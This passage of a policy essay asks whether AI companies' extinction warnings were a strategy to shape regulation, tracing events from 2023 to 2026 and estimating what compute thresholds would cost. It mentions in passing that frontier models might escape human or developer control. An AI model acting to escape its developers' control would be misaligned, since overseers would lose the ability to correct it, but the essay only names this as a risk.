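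The best example of the warning reaching a powerful politician is a speech that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave in September 2023. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, describes how she repeated the wording of the extinction statement. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. The Commission's lists of AI risks in 2021 had not mentioned the collapse of society.

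The statement evidently changed how she spoke. Its effect on the law is harder to see, because three months before her speech the Parliament had approved its version of the AI Act, which included duties for the makers of foundation models. AlgorithmWatch adds that she pushed to weaken the Act a few months after the speech. Birhane and colleagues date her explicit call for deregulation to October 2025, two years after the speech, so it could have had many other causes.

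### Safety tests as a reason to wait

A subtler version of the effect claim concerns the companies' safety work more than their warnings. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) start from Tim Wu's argument that people can use computer code to reduce the burden a law places on them. Wu, a legal scholar, made this argument in 2003, when file-sharing networks were undermining copyright. Yew and Judge think AI companies use safety tests in a similar way, to influence future laws.

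In Yew and Judge's account, a company promises to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached some dangerous level of ability. It describes the tests as scientific, which makes the promise credible, but also says the science is young, which makes a binding law seem premature. Governments and universities then help to improve the tests, often with the companies' money, and their involvement makes the voluntary system look more respectable. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire can't cross it.

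The companies' own statements support the middle steps of the capture argument. In 2023 OpenAI told American officials that testing of risks and capabilities was "nascent" and that government should help it mature. Anthropic used the same word in 2024 to argue against detailed legislation in California. Anthropic had also assured customers in 2023 that its safety policy would "not alter current uses of Claude", so the policy initially cost it little in sales.

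But the two descriptions of the tests can both be true, since a test can be good enough to make a company hold back a model and still too crude for a court to use in fining the company. Yew and Judge accept that such measures may protect people, and they don't identify a bill that legislators dropped because the tests existed. The AI Now Institute thinks the result was visible by August 2024, when the American government's AI safety institute signed research agreements with developers. It regards the agreements as a sign that officials had agreed to defer to the industry's expertise. But officials who wanted to examine an unreleased model would have needed the developer's cooperation in any case, because no law compelled it.

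Several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry. One said the companies' published safety policies and their promises to the White House had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Concern about future dangers may add to the companies' influence, because officials who want to measure those dangers depend on the firms that own the models. An official investigating a biased hiring tool, by contrast, can get much of the evidence from employers and applicants.

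### The staff paid by Open Philanthropy

The most specific evidence that money directed Washington's attention towards extinction comes from an October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

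The three senators who led on AI for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of the fellows working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's office had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI, and his spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with his licensing plan. Open Philanthropy had also given far larger sums to institutions that advise Congress, including $97 million to a Georgetown University centre over several years and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation in the spring of 2023. It had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement.

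Critics told Bordelon that this would draw attention away from present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress pays attention to a technology once and then moves on. Deborah Raji, who also objected to the compute threshold, feared the network would help introduce licences that only a few companies could obtain.

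Open Philanthropy denied acting for the companies. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it took no part in choosing or placing the fellows and that nobody involved was trying to make money. Horizon's director said the programme did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. A planning document from August 2022 had said the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity.

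The reply is right that a foundation is different from an AI company, but Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz, its main funder, had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from the investment back into philanthropy. If he does, he will gain influence from Anthropic's success but not personal wealth.

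Two details in Bordelon's article make it hard to see the network as a front for the companies. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed several people a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He asked them to keep it off the public internet, and RAND later said it was unfinished. He sent the email four weeks before Altman's testimony, so licensing had advocates in Congress before Altman proposed it there. In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy was thus funding people who promoted a rule that a co-founder of Anthropic, the company closest to it, publicly rejected.

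In Yandle's terms, the network looks much more like the Baptists than the bootleggers. That weakens an accusation of capture, which under Carpenter and Moss's definition requires action by the industry. The claim about the network's effect still stands, because a fellow who persuades a senator to work on extinction risk takes up the senator's time regardless of who pays the fellow. The article establishes that the fellows had access but doesn't identify a bill on bias, privacy or copyright that a senator put aside because of them.

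Google and Microsoft also helped to fund congressional AI staff, according to another 2023 Politico report that Wei and colleagues cite. One former congressional staffer told Wei that a congressional office is sometimes less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation when it has technical experts.

### The paper on frontier regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the licensing idea its fullest public treatment. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI developer: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with the research arm of Cohere. A ninth worked on the paper while a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came mainly from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Two of the three people credited in the paper with a significant part in the writing, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI.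 Nobody from Anthropic was an author, but Clark gave comments, as did Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

According to a note under the names, the authors don't all endorse every claim and don't speak for their employers. This fits Hao's report that some of them had doubts. Still, OpenAI's staff had helped lead the writing of a proposal for regulating OpenAI, and officials seeking expert advice on the subject that summer would have found the proposal hard to avoid.

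Anderljung and colleagues argue that frontier models are hard to regulate for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly, especially if anyone can download them. They conclude that companies' own efforts are a useful start but probably not enough. Governments should therefore:

- organise the writing of safety standards;
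- require developers to register and report, so that officials know what they are building;
- make sure that developers follow the standards.

The paper presents licensing as one option for enforcement, without insisting on it. Another is an authority that could find and punish violations after the fact. Developers would need a licence to release a frontier model, and potentially to develop one. The paper warns against both regulating too heavily and moving too slowly. It also says governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems, which it treats as a separate task.

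Their definition of a frontier model covers abilities such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon, escaping human control, and producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each person. They judged that the models then on sale did not yet appear to have these abilities to a degree that threatened public safety. OpenAI's ChatGPT would therefore have fallen outside the strictest rules, as it would have under *Governance of superintelligence*.

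A regulator needs to know which models to examine before anyone has tested them, so the authors suggested starting with those trained on "some very large amount of computational resources". They gave no number in that passage and admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law, but they discussed a legal definition in an appendix. Hao traces the figure of 10^26 operations to this paper.

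### The promises and the executive order

The White House announced the voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023, two weeks after the paper appeared. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to have people inside and outside their companies test their models for dangers, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to share information about risks. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, to publish reports on what their systems could and couldn't do, and to do research on bias and privacy.

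Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on much the same subjects came into force. The document named no inspector and set no penalty. Very little in it applied to products already on sale, and the leading companies were already doing, or had said they would do, most of what they promised.

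President Biden's executive order of 30 October made some of this compulsory. Under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. The Commerce Department could revise both numbers. The order did not require companies to get a licence, and a company that reported alarming test results could still release the model.

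The order also had sections on discrimination, workers, consumers and privacy, which directed agencies to write guidance or use their existing powers. It requested recommendations from the patent and copyright offices. But most of these instructions applied to officials, and the main new duty on developers came from the part about catastrophic risks.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it. The revocation did not cancel the promises that the companies themselves had made in July 2023, but no official had ever had the power to enforce them.

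### What 10^26 operations cost

The effect of the threshold depends on who could afford to reach it. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. In a real training run it might manage 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. One chip would therefore do 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. At that rate, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour would cost roughly $140 million.

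| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up with $10 million to spend | 7.2 × 10^24 | 5 million | $10 million |
| The order's general threshold | 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million |
| The order's threshold for biological data | 10^23 | 69,000 | $139,000 |

These figures are illustrative and leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. If chips cost $4 an hour, the bill doubles. But on any reasonable assumptions, the general reporting duty applied to the largest developers and their richest challengers. The start-up in the table could have trained a model 13 times as large without having to report it. The biological threshold is an exception, since a university laboratory could have crossed it.

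The reporting duty was also cheap for the companies it covered. Five people employed at $300,000 a year to prepare the reports would come to $1.5 million, or about one per cent of the cost of the training run, which is too little to keep out anyone who can afford the run.

A licence could have been very different, because officials can delay or refuse it. Suppose a company rents 25,000 chips for $1.2 million a day and has to wait 90 days for permission to train a model. If the chips stand idle, the delay costs $108 million, almost as much as the training. Google could use the chips for other work in the meantime, but a newcomer with a single model might run out of money.

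One standard that Anderljung and colleagues proposed would have created a further problem for developers of open-weight models. It required developers to update a model's safeguards if new dangers came to light after release. OpenAI could do that on its own servers, but Meta couldn't do it for a model that people had already downloaded, however much it spent. A licence that depended on this standard would have removed a free alternative to the products of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

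Even with a licence requirement, the threshold would have mattered. Meta reported that it trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, its main open-weight model of 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is well under the order's threshold of 10^26, so a licence requirement set there would not have covered the model. A lower threshold could have, and so could one based on dangerous abilities, which Altman told the Senate he preferred.

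### Whether computation measures danger

Critics of the threshold say it measures the wrong thing, and some of their best evidence comes from the paper that proposed it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that better data and new algorithms can produce leading performance without the largest amounts of computation. They also describe how researchers asked a narrow drug-discovery program for the most poisonous molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues excluded such specialised programs from their definition and suggested that other rules should deal with them.

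A company can also design its training to stay under a limit. Yew and Judge cite Sara Hooker, one of the 24 co-authors, who argued in 2024 that companies could get around compute thresholds with techniques such as federated learning, which spreads training over many separate machines.

The threshold did have practical advantages. A company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training a model, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. The amount of computation is also hard to dispute. The threshold was a defensible way to decide which developers should send in a report, because a mistake would do little harm, but it would have been a poor way to decide which models were safe.

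A fixed number also goes out of date. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to refine the definition over time, and Altman had given the Senate the same advice about any compute threshold. The order let the Commerce Department revise the figure.

Without such revisions, cheaper chips would bring more firms up to the threshold, while better algorithms could let the best laboratories stay below it. A threshold that protected small developers in 2023 could eventually have favoured whichever company had the best algorithms, without anyone planning it.

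### Barriers to rivals

The rules of 2023 did not keep competitors out. Small developers fell below the threshold, large ones could easily afford to report, and open-weight models remained legal. The barrier to entry that some see in the 2023 policy turn was part of the licensing plan that Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced in September, which never became law.

Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, observes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. He expects teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups whose work AI threatens to put pressure on an AI regulator too. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. A former congressional staffer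 disagreed in part, and said that large companies may want the law to adopt their existing practices, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. The order's requirement to report safety tests came close to doing this, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already tested their models. But a rival had to report only the results of whatever tests it ran, and the order set no standard for it to meet.

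### Weak rules

The companies benefited more clearly from how little governments required of them. In the United States they could sell their products under existing law, their promises carried no penalty if broken, and the one significant reporting duty lasted less than 15 months.

It is much less clear that talk of extinction caused this. Officials justified the reporting duty by citing the danger of catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so concern about these dangers produced the strictest rule that American developers faced. Without that concern, the order would probably have required less of them. The warnings could have weakened regulation overall only by preventing a stricter rule on present harms, and the American government was not close to adopting one.

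There is also little sign that companies overwhelmed officials with technical evidence, at least in public. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society cited more research and law. Private meetings, which the experts in Wei's study thought mattered a great deal, leave no comparable record.

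### Attention

The diversion of attention is the most plausible of the three gains and the hardest to measure. Von der Leyen adopted the language of the extinction statement, Britain organised a summit around catastrophic risk, and Open Philanthropy paid for staff in the offices of senators who were planning AI laws. Bordelon reported that researchers with ties to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on regulating advanced AI. Officials' time is limited, so some of this probably displaced other work.

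It is hard to show that the other work would have led to a law. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who counted more than 15 Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020 at which technology executives promoted a narrow idea of privacy based on users' individual choices. Congress passed no general privacy law in those years, when almost nobody there was discussing extinction, and it passed none in 2023 either. The companies' ordinary lobbying and the divisions in Congress explain the earlier failure and may explain the later one just as well.

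Agencies and courts continued to address present harms. The Federal Trade Commission opened its investigation of OpenAI two months after Altman's testimony, and in December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Neither action required a new law from Congress. If the public in the United States lost anything because of the warnings, it was most likely in legislation, where the companies already had the most lobbyists and a new law was least likely to pass.

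## What the companies did after 2023

In the three years after the 2023 policy turn, federal officials lost interest in extinction risk while states began to write binding rules. We can use both changes to test the intent claim. Executives who meant their warnings about extinction should have kept making them even when it was against their interests to do so. If they were using the warnings as a tool, they should have dropped them when governments stopped rewarding them, and opposed binding rules once legislators had drafted some.

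If Mallaby's account of competition is right, an executive's opposition to a law that restrains every leading laboratory is stronger evidence than his refusal to pause unilaterally, which proves little.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill of this kind written by the state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued over harms such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. A start-up would have had no obligations unless it spent more than $10 million adapting one of these models. The bill was milder than what Altman had proposed to the Senate because it required no licence.

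OpenAI opposed Wiener's bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules for frontier models should come from Congress. Wiener answered that Kwon had not criticised a single provision, and that the bill would cover any company doing business in California, even if the company moved elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

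Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a federal agency. But Congress was not close to passing such rules in 2024, so the preference placed no immediate limits on OpenAI, whereas the bill would have bound it within months. The tool theory predicts this conduct, which Lovely also cites against the idea that the companies wanted strict rules to shut out rivals.

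Anthropic gave the bill qualified support after helping to weaken it. In July it asked legislators to remove a proposed state agency from the bill and to stop officials enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this. In August Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. He did not ask Newsom to sign it. Anthropic's role in weakening the bill may be a case of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, but the changes may also have helped the bill pass.

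Google sided with OpenAI. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said publicly that California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because he thought a rule based on model size could give the public false confidence about smaller models.

### OpenAI under a new government

By early 2025, warnings of catastrophe had no obvious political value in Washington. President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and in February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In March, OpenAI asked the administration to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation, and to protect their freedom to train on copyrighted work.

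Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had proposed an agency that would license the most capable models. He told Ted Cruz's commerce committee that making developers get government approval before releasing models would be disastrous. He wanted a single federal framework with a "light touch".

In 2023 Altman had proposed a licence for models above some level of capability, which is a system of prior approval. He rejected that principle as soon as the government's preferences changed, and nothing he had said in 2023 prepared senators for the reversal. He could have argued that the models of 2025 were still below the level he had meant, or that Chinese competition had changed his mind. Even so, this is the clearest case among the three companies of an executive doing what the tool theory predicts.

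It fits less well with what he said about danger. In July 2025 he told a Federal Reserve conference that he still worried about a hostile group getting superintelligence first, and about people losing control of AI. He was still giving these warnings after he had stopped asking for strict rules. If he had given them only to get those rules, he would have had no reason to continue, though the warnings may still have helped him raise money or attract attention.

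OpenAI's leaders also spent money on politics. Greg Brockman, its president, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including from Andreessen Horowitz. The group opposes separate state rules on AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier models. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. These gifts were personal and did not come from Altman, but they are good evidence of how Brockman, who co-wrote *Governance of superintelligence*, wanted legislators to treat binding rules once they were proposed.

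In September 2026 the company's leaders changed direction again. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei published an essay on the 12th calling for a slowdown, and that Altman agreed within hours. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed their own plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to adopt shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to prove their safeguards before each further step. They still think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The plan resembles their 2023 suggestion that leading developers might agree to limit each year's growth in capability.

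In the autumn of 2026, the government was not rewarding such statements. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the September warnings met political intransigence in Washington, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that in October lawmakers regarded AI leaders as a growing political liability. Altman's conduct in 2025 looks opportunistic, but if he had only been following official opinion, he would have stayed quiet that autumn.

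He had other reasons to speak up. OpenAI had disclosed in August that it paused training for two weeks after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. VandeHei and Allen also cite a colleague's report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed the companies could no longer safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. The security incident and his employees' fears might have led him to call for limits even if he did not share those fears.

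### Anthropic and the states

Anthropic behaved differently in 2025. When Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*. In September the company endorsed SB 53, Wiener's replacement for the bill Newsom had vetoed, and Newsom signed it. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had already joined European or federal arrangements. When New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act in December, both companies said they supported it.

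Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which required little change from the company because it already published a safety framework. This fits Dickinson's worry that companies turn their internal practices into everybody's standard. The political consequences were more serious. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering. His influence over federal contracts and export rules made him a dangerous opponent for an AI company, but Anthropic kept supporting AI safeguards. In February 2026 it funded the opposite side from Brockman, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour such safeguards.

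The following summer, Anthropic gained a commercial reason to want clear rules. The Trump administration froze the company's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, as Axios reported in July. Any company in that position would want a law that let officials block a model only under narrow, specified conditions.

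In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each laboratory periodically and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The bill would also override some state laws.

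Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thinks the draft might even have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, and that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety.

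Anthropic replied that it had openly advocated the bill's proposals since June. That answers the charge of secrecy fairly well, but not the charge that the bill was weak. Amodei had called for an agency modelled on the one that regulates aviation, with power to block unsafe models. An agency that may act only against an imminent disaster has much less power than an aviation regulator, which can ground an aircraft on weaker evidence. The draft is the best evidence against Anthropic in this period. It shows that the company asked for a rule that would have protected its releases while Amodei was warning the public about them, though it doesn't show that he disbelieved his warnings.

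Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company soon said it would revise the bill. In Yandle's terms, the safety advocates who objected were the Baptists and the company was the bootlegger. The advocates could object only because somebody had leaked the draft.

### Amodei's November plan

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026) published a stricter proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and control of the general pace of development. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block training as well as release. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,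 calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. The leaked bill had taken the opposite approach to state law.

He may have changed the plan because the critics persuaded him or because they embarrassed the company. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

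Amodei also announced two steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, which he called very substantial given that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable.

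The second promise is small beside the law he proposes. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new leading model every four months.

| Length of the wait | Days a year on which researchers must use the older model |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's promise) | 42 |
| 60 days (lower figure for the law) | 180 |
| 90 days (upper figure for the law) | 270 |

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, had earlier compared Amodei's September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he scathingly concluded that he should have said 85 rather than 50.

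Amodei could reply that a company that waited 90 days alone might lose its lead to one that didn't wait, which is Mallaby's collective action problem. The gap between 14 days and 90 roughly fits that explanation, but it would also fit a company that wanted credit for restraint without giving up much.

Investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt Anthropic much. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the essay appeared. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One day's trading can have many causes, but the investment firm Wedbush also expected no material near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was sincere enough to accept a financial loss.

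Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good creates a further problem for the test. He writes that thousands of candidates have applied, that many joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Customers and journalists sometimes respond similarly. He offers this to explain how good practices spread, but it also means that caution brings Anthropic scarce engineers and favourable publicity, so a warning that would hurt another company may benefit Anthropic.

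### Google and Hassabis

For Google DeepMind, the test has to consider Demis Hassabis and the company separately. In March 2025 Google asked the Trump administration for national rules that would override state laws on frontier models, along with broad freedom to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI wanted something similar. Google's lobbying changed less than Altman's did, because Google had opposed a central AI agency in 2023 and had never promised to support strict rules.

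In February 2025 Google withdrew its pledge not to use AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition and the need for democracies to lead. His reversal concerned weapons, not extinction, but it shows that once competition became fierce he would give up a safeguard he had negotiated when he sold DeepMind.

The three companies did accept a binding law in Europe. In the summer of 2025 all three signed the code of practice that shows developers how to comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including checks for loss of control. Google said it feared the Act would slow AI in Europe, and Meta refused to sign. The law had already passed, so signing was partly a way to make compliance more predictable.

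In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises stockbrokers under federal oversight. At first, laboratories would voluntarily share their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests worked well, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

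The proposal amounts to licensing by a body that would get most of its money from the companies it examines. Hassabis wants the industry to pay because testing needs expensive computers and expert staff. He told Axios that a majority of the board would be independent. Brokers also fund FINRA, which regulates them, and that alone does not make it their captive. But the AI companies would help design the first tests, and an official who depended on them for money, models and methods would find it hard to fail a company.

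His funding arrangement is still better in one respect than the one in Anthropic's leaked bill, because a laboratory can't take its business elsewhere if there is only one standards body. The bill let laboratories pay their evaluators directly, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who reported bad results would keep that year's fee but might lose the next year's contract. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis.

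Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on regularly updated tests, which would avoid the main weakness of a compute threshold. Start-ups and universities would be exempt until their models scored highly enough. Open-weight models at the frontier would also have to pass, and he would expect laboratories to help fix critical flaws discovered after release. This duty would again be hardest on open-weight developers, although Hassabis wants open-source developers represented on the board.

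We can infer little about Hassabis's sincerity from the timing, because he had already heard "very positive" signals from the administration in his private briefings and so was not defying anyone. Unlike Altman, he doesn't appear to have asked a government for strict rules and then fought the same idea in public, though consistency is easier for him because he seldom says publicly what he wants.

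### Sacks's accusation

Sacks, by now a former White House adviser who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, renewed his charge as soon as Amodei's November essay appeared. He called the plan obvious regulatory capture, saying it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Safety advocates respond, according to VandeHei and Allen, that small models anyone can download and alter may also be dangerous. Sacks is a venture capitalist with a financial interest in start-ups' costs, as Andreessen Horowitz had in 2023.

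The dispute depends heavily on the threshold. In October Sacks complained that Anthropic's draft bill treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November he put today's leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

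At 2023 chip speeds and prices, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, and one of 10^27 about $1.4 billion. A $2 million outside evaluation would add 14 per cent to the smaller developer's costs and about 0.14 per cent to the larger one's. Sacks's figure for the leading models may be too high, since companies seldom publish theirs, but even at 10^26 the percentage increase would be ten times as large for the smaller developer. His argument about fixed costs is sound for any start-up that the rule covers.

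Amodei had answered the general accusation in August, after Sacks repeated it on a podcast. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that he said Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He also said that many of the rules it supported exempted firms with low revenue or small training budgets. This is true of SB 53, which keeps its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A similar exemption would remove most of Sacks's objection to a threshold of 10^25, but without one he would be largely right.

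The charge of regulatory capture also fits some parts of the November plan much better than others. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would mainly affect whichever company had just trained the strongest model, and Anthropic would be among the first affected. A start-up several months behind could use the time to catch up.

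On the same podcast, the investor Gavin Baker said several people had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this complete nonsense. Baker's claim is second-hand and deserves little weight.

Sacks attacked the leaked bill for covering too many companies, and Hashim attacked it for restraining them too little. They could both be right, because a law that covered many firms but set a high threshold for government action would make those firms pay for evaluations while seldom stopping a dangerous model. Such a law would suit a large laboratory very well.

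Some critics object even if Amodei is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants for the sake of argument that his concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in *The New Republic*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Hao makes much the same argument about democratic legitimacy, which evidence about motive cannot answer.

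In September, Sacks told the laboratories to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability would spare careful start-ups fixed costs, but it works badly for catastrophes, because no company could pay for one and courts can act only afterwards.

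| Proposal | Main duty | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Safety plan, shutdown and yearly audit | Developers spending over $100 million on a model |
| SB 53 (2025, in force) | Published safety framework and incident reports | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Hassabis's standards body (July 2026) | Tests before release, voluntary at first | Frontier laboratories, with extra difficulty for open-weight ones |
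| Anthropic's leaked bill (October 2026) | Periodic outside evaluation | Developers above the threshold, which Sacks expects to include start-ups |
| Amodei's plan (November 2026) | Audits, resident evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Frontier companies, with the wait falling on the leaders |
| Altman and Brockman's limits (November 2026) | Proof of safeguards before each step in capability | The few laboratories near superintelligence |
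| Sacks's liability (September 2026) | Compensation for harm | Companies whose products injure people, and victims they can't repay |

### How far the test reaches

The three companies behaved too differently for one explanation to fit them all. Altman asked for licences when senators were receptive and called prior approval disastrous when they were not, which fits the tool theory better than it fits sincerity. Amodei kept warning under a hostile administration, which fits sincerity better, though his company also tried to narrow the rules that would bind it. Hassabis said little in public while Google lobbied for light rules, which is consistent with almost any theory.

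The warnings executives gave in 2026 are poor evidence of whether their 2023 warnings were sincere, because the technology had changed. Hassabis called the AI-driven cyber risks of 2026 "warning shots". On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, although the attack needs too much computing to be practical. Such results could have alarmed even an executive who had cynically exaggerated the danger in 2023, and that executive's warnings would then have been much the same as those of one who had been sincere throughout.

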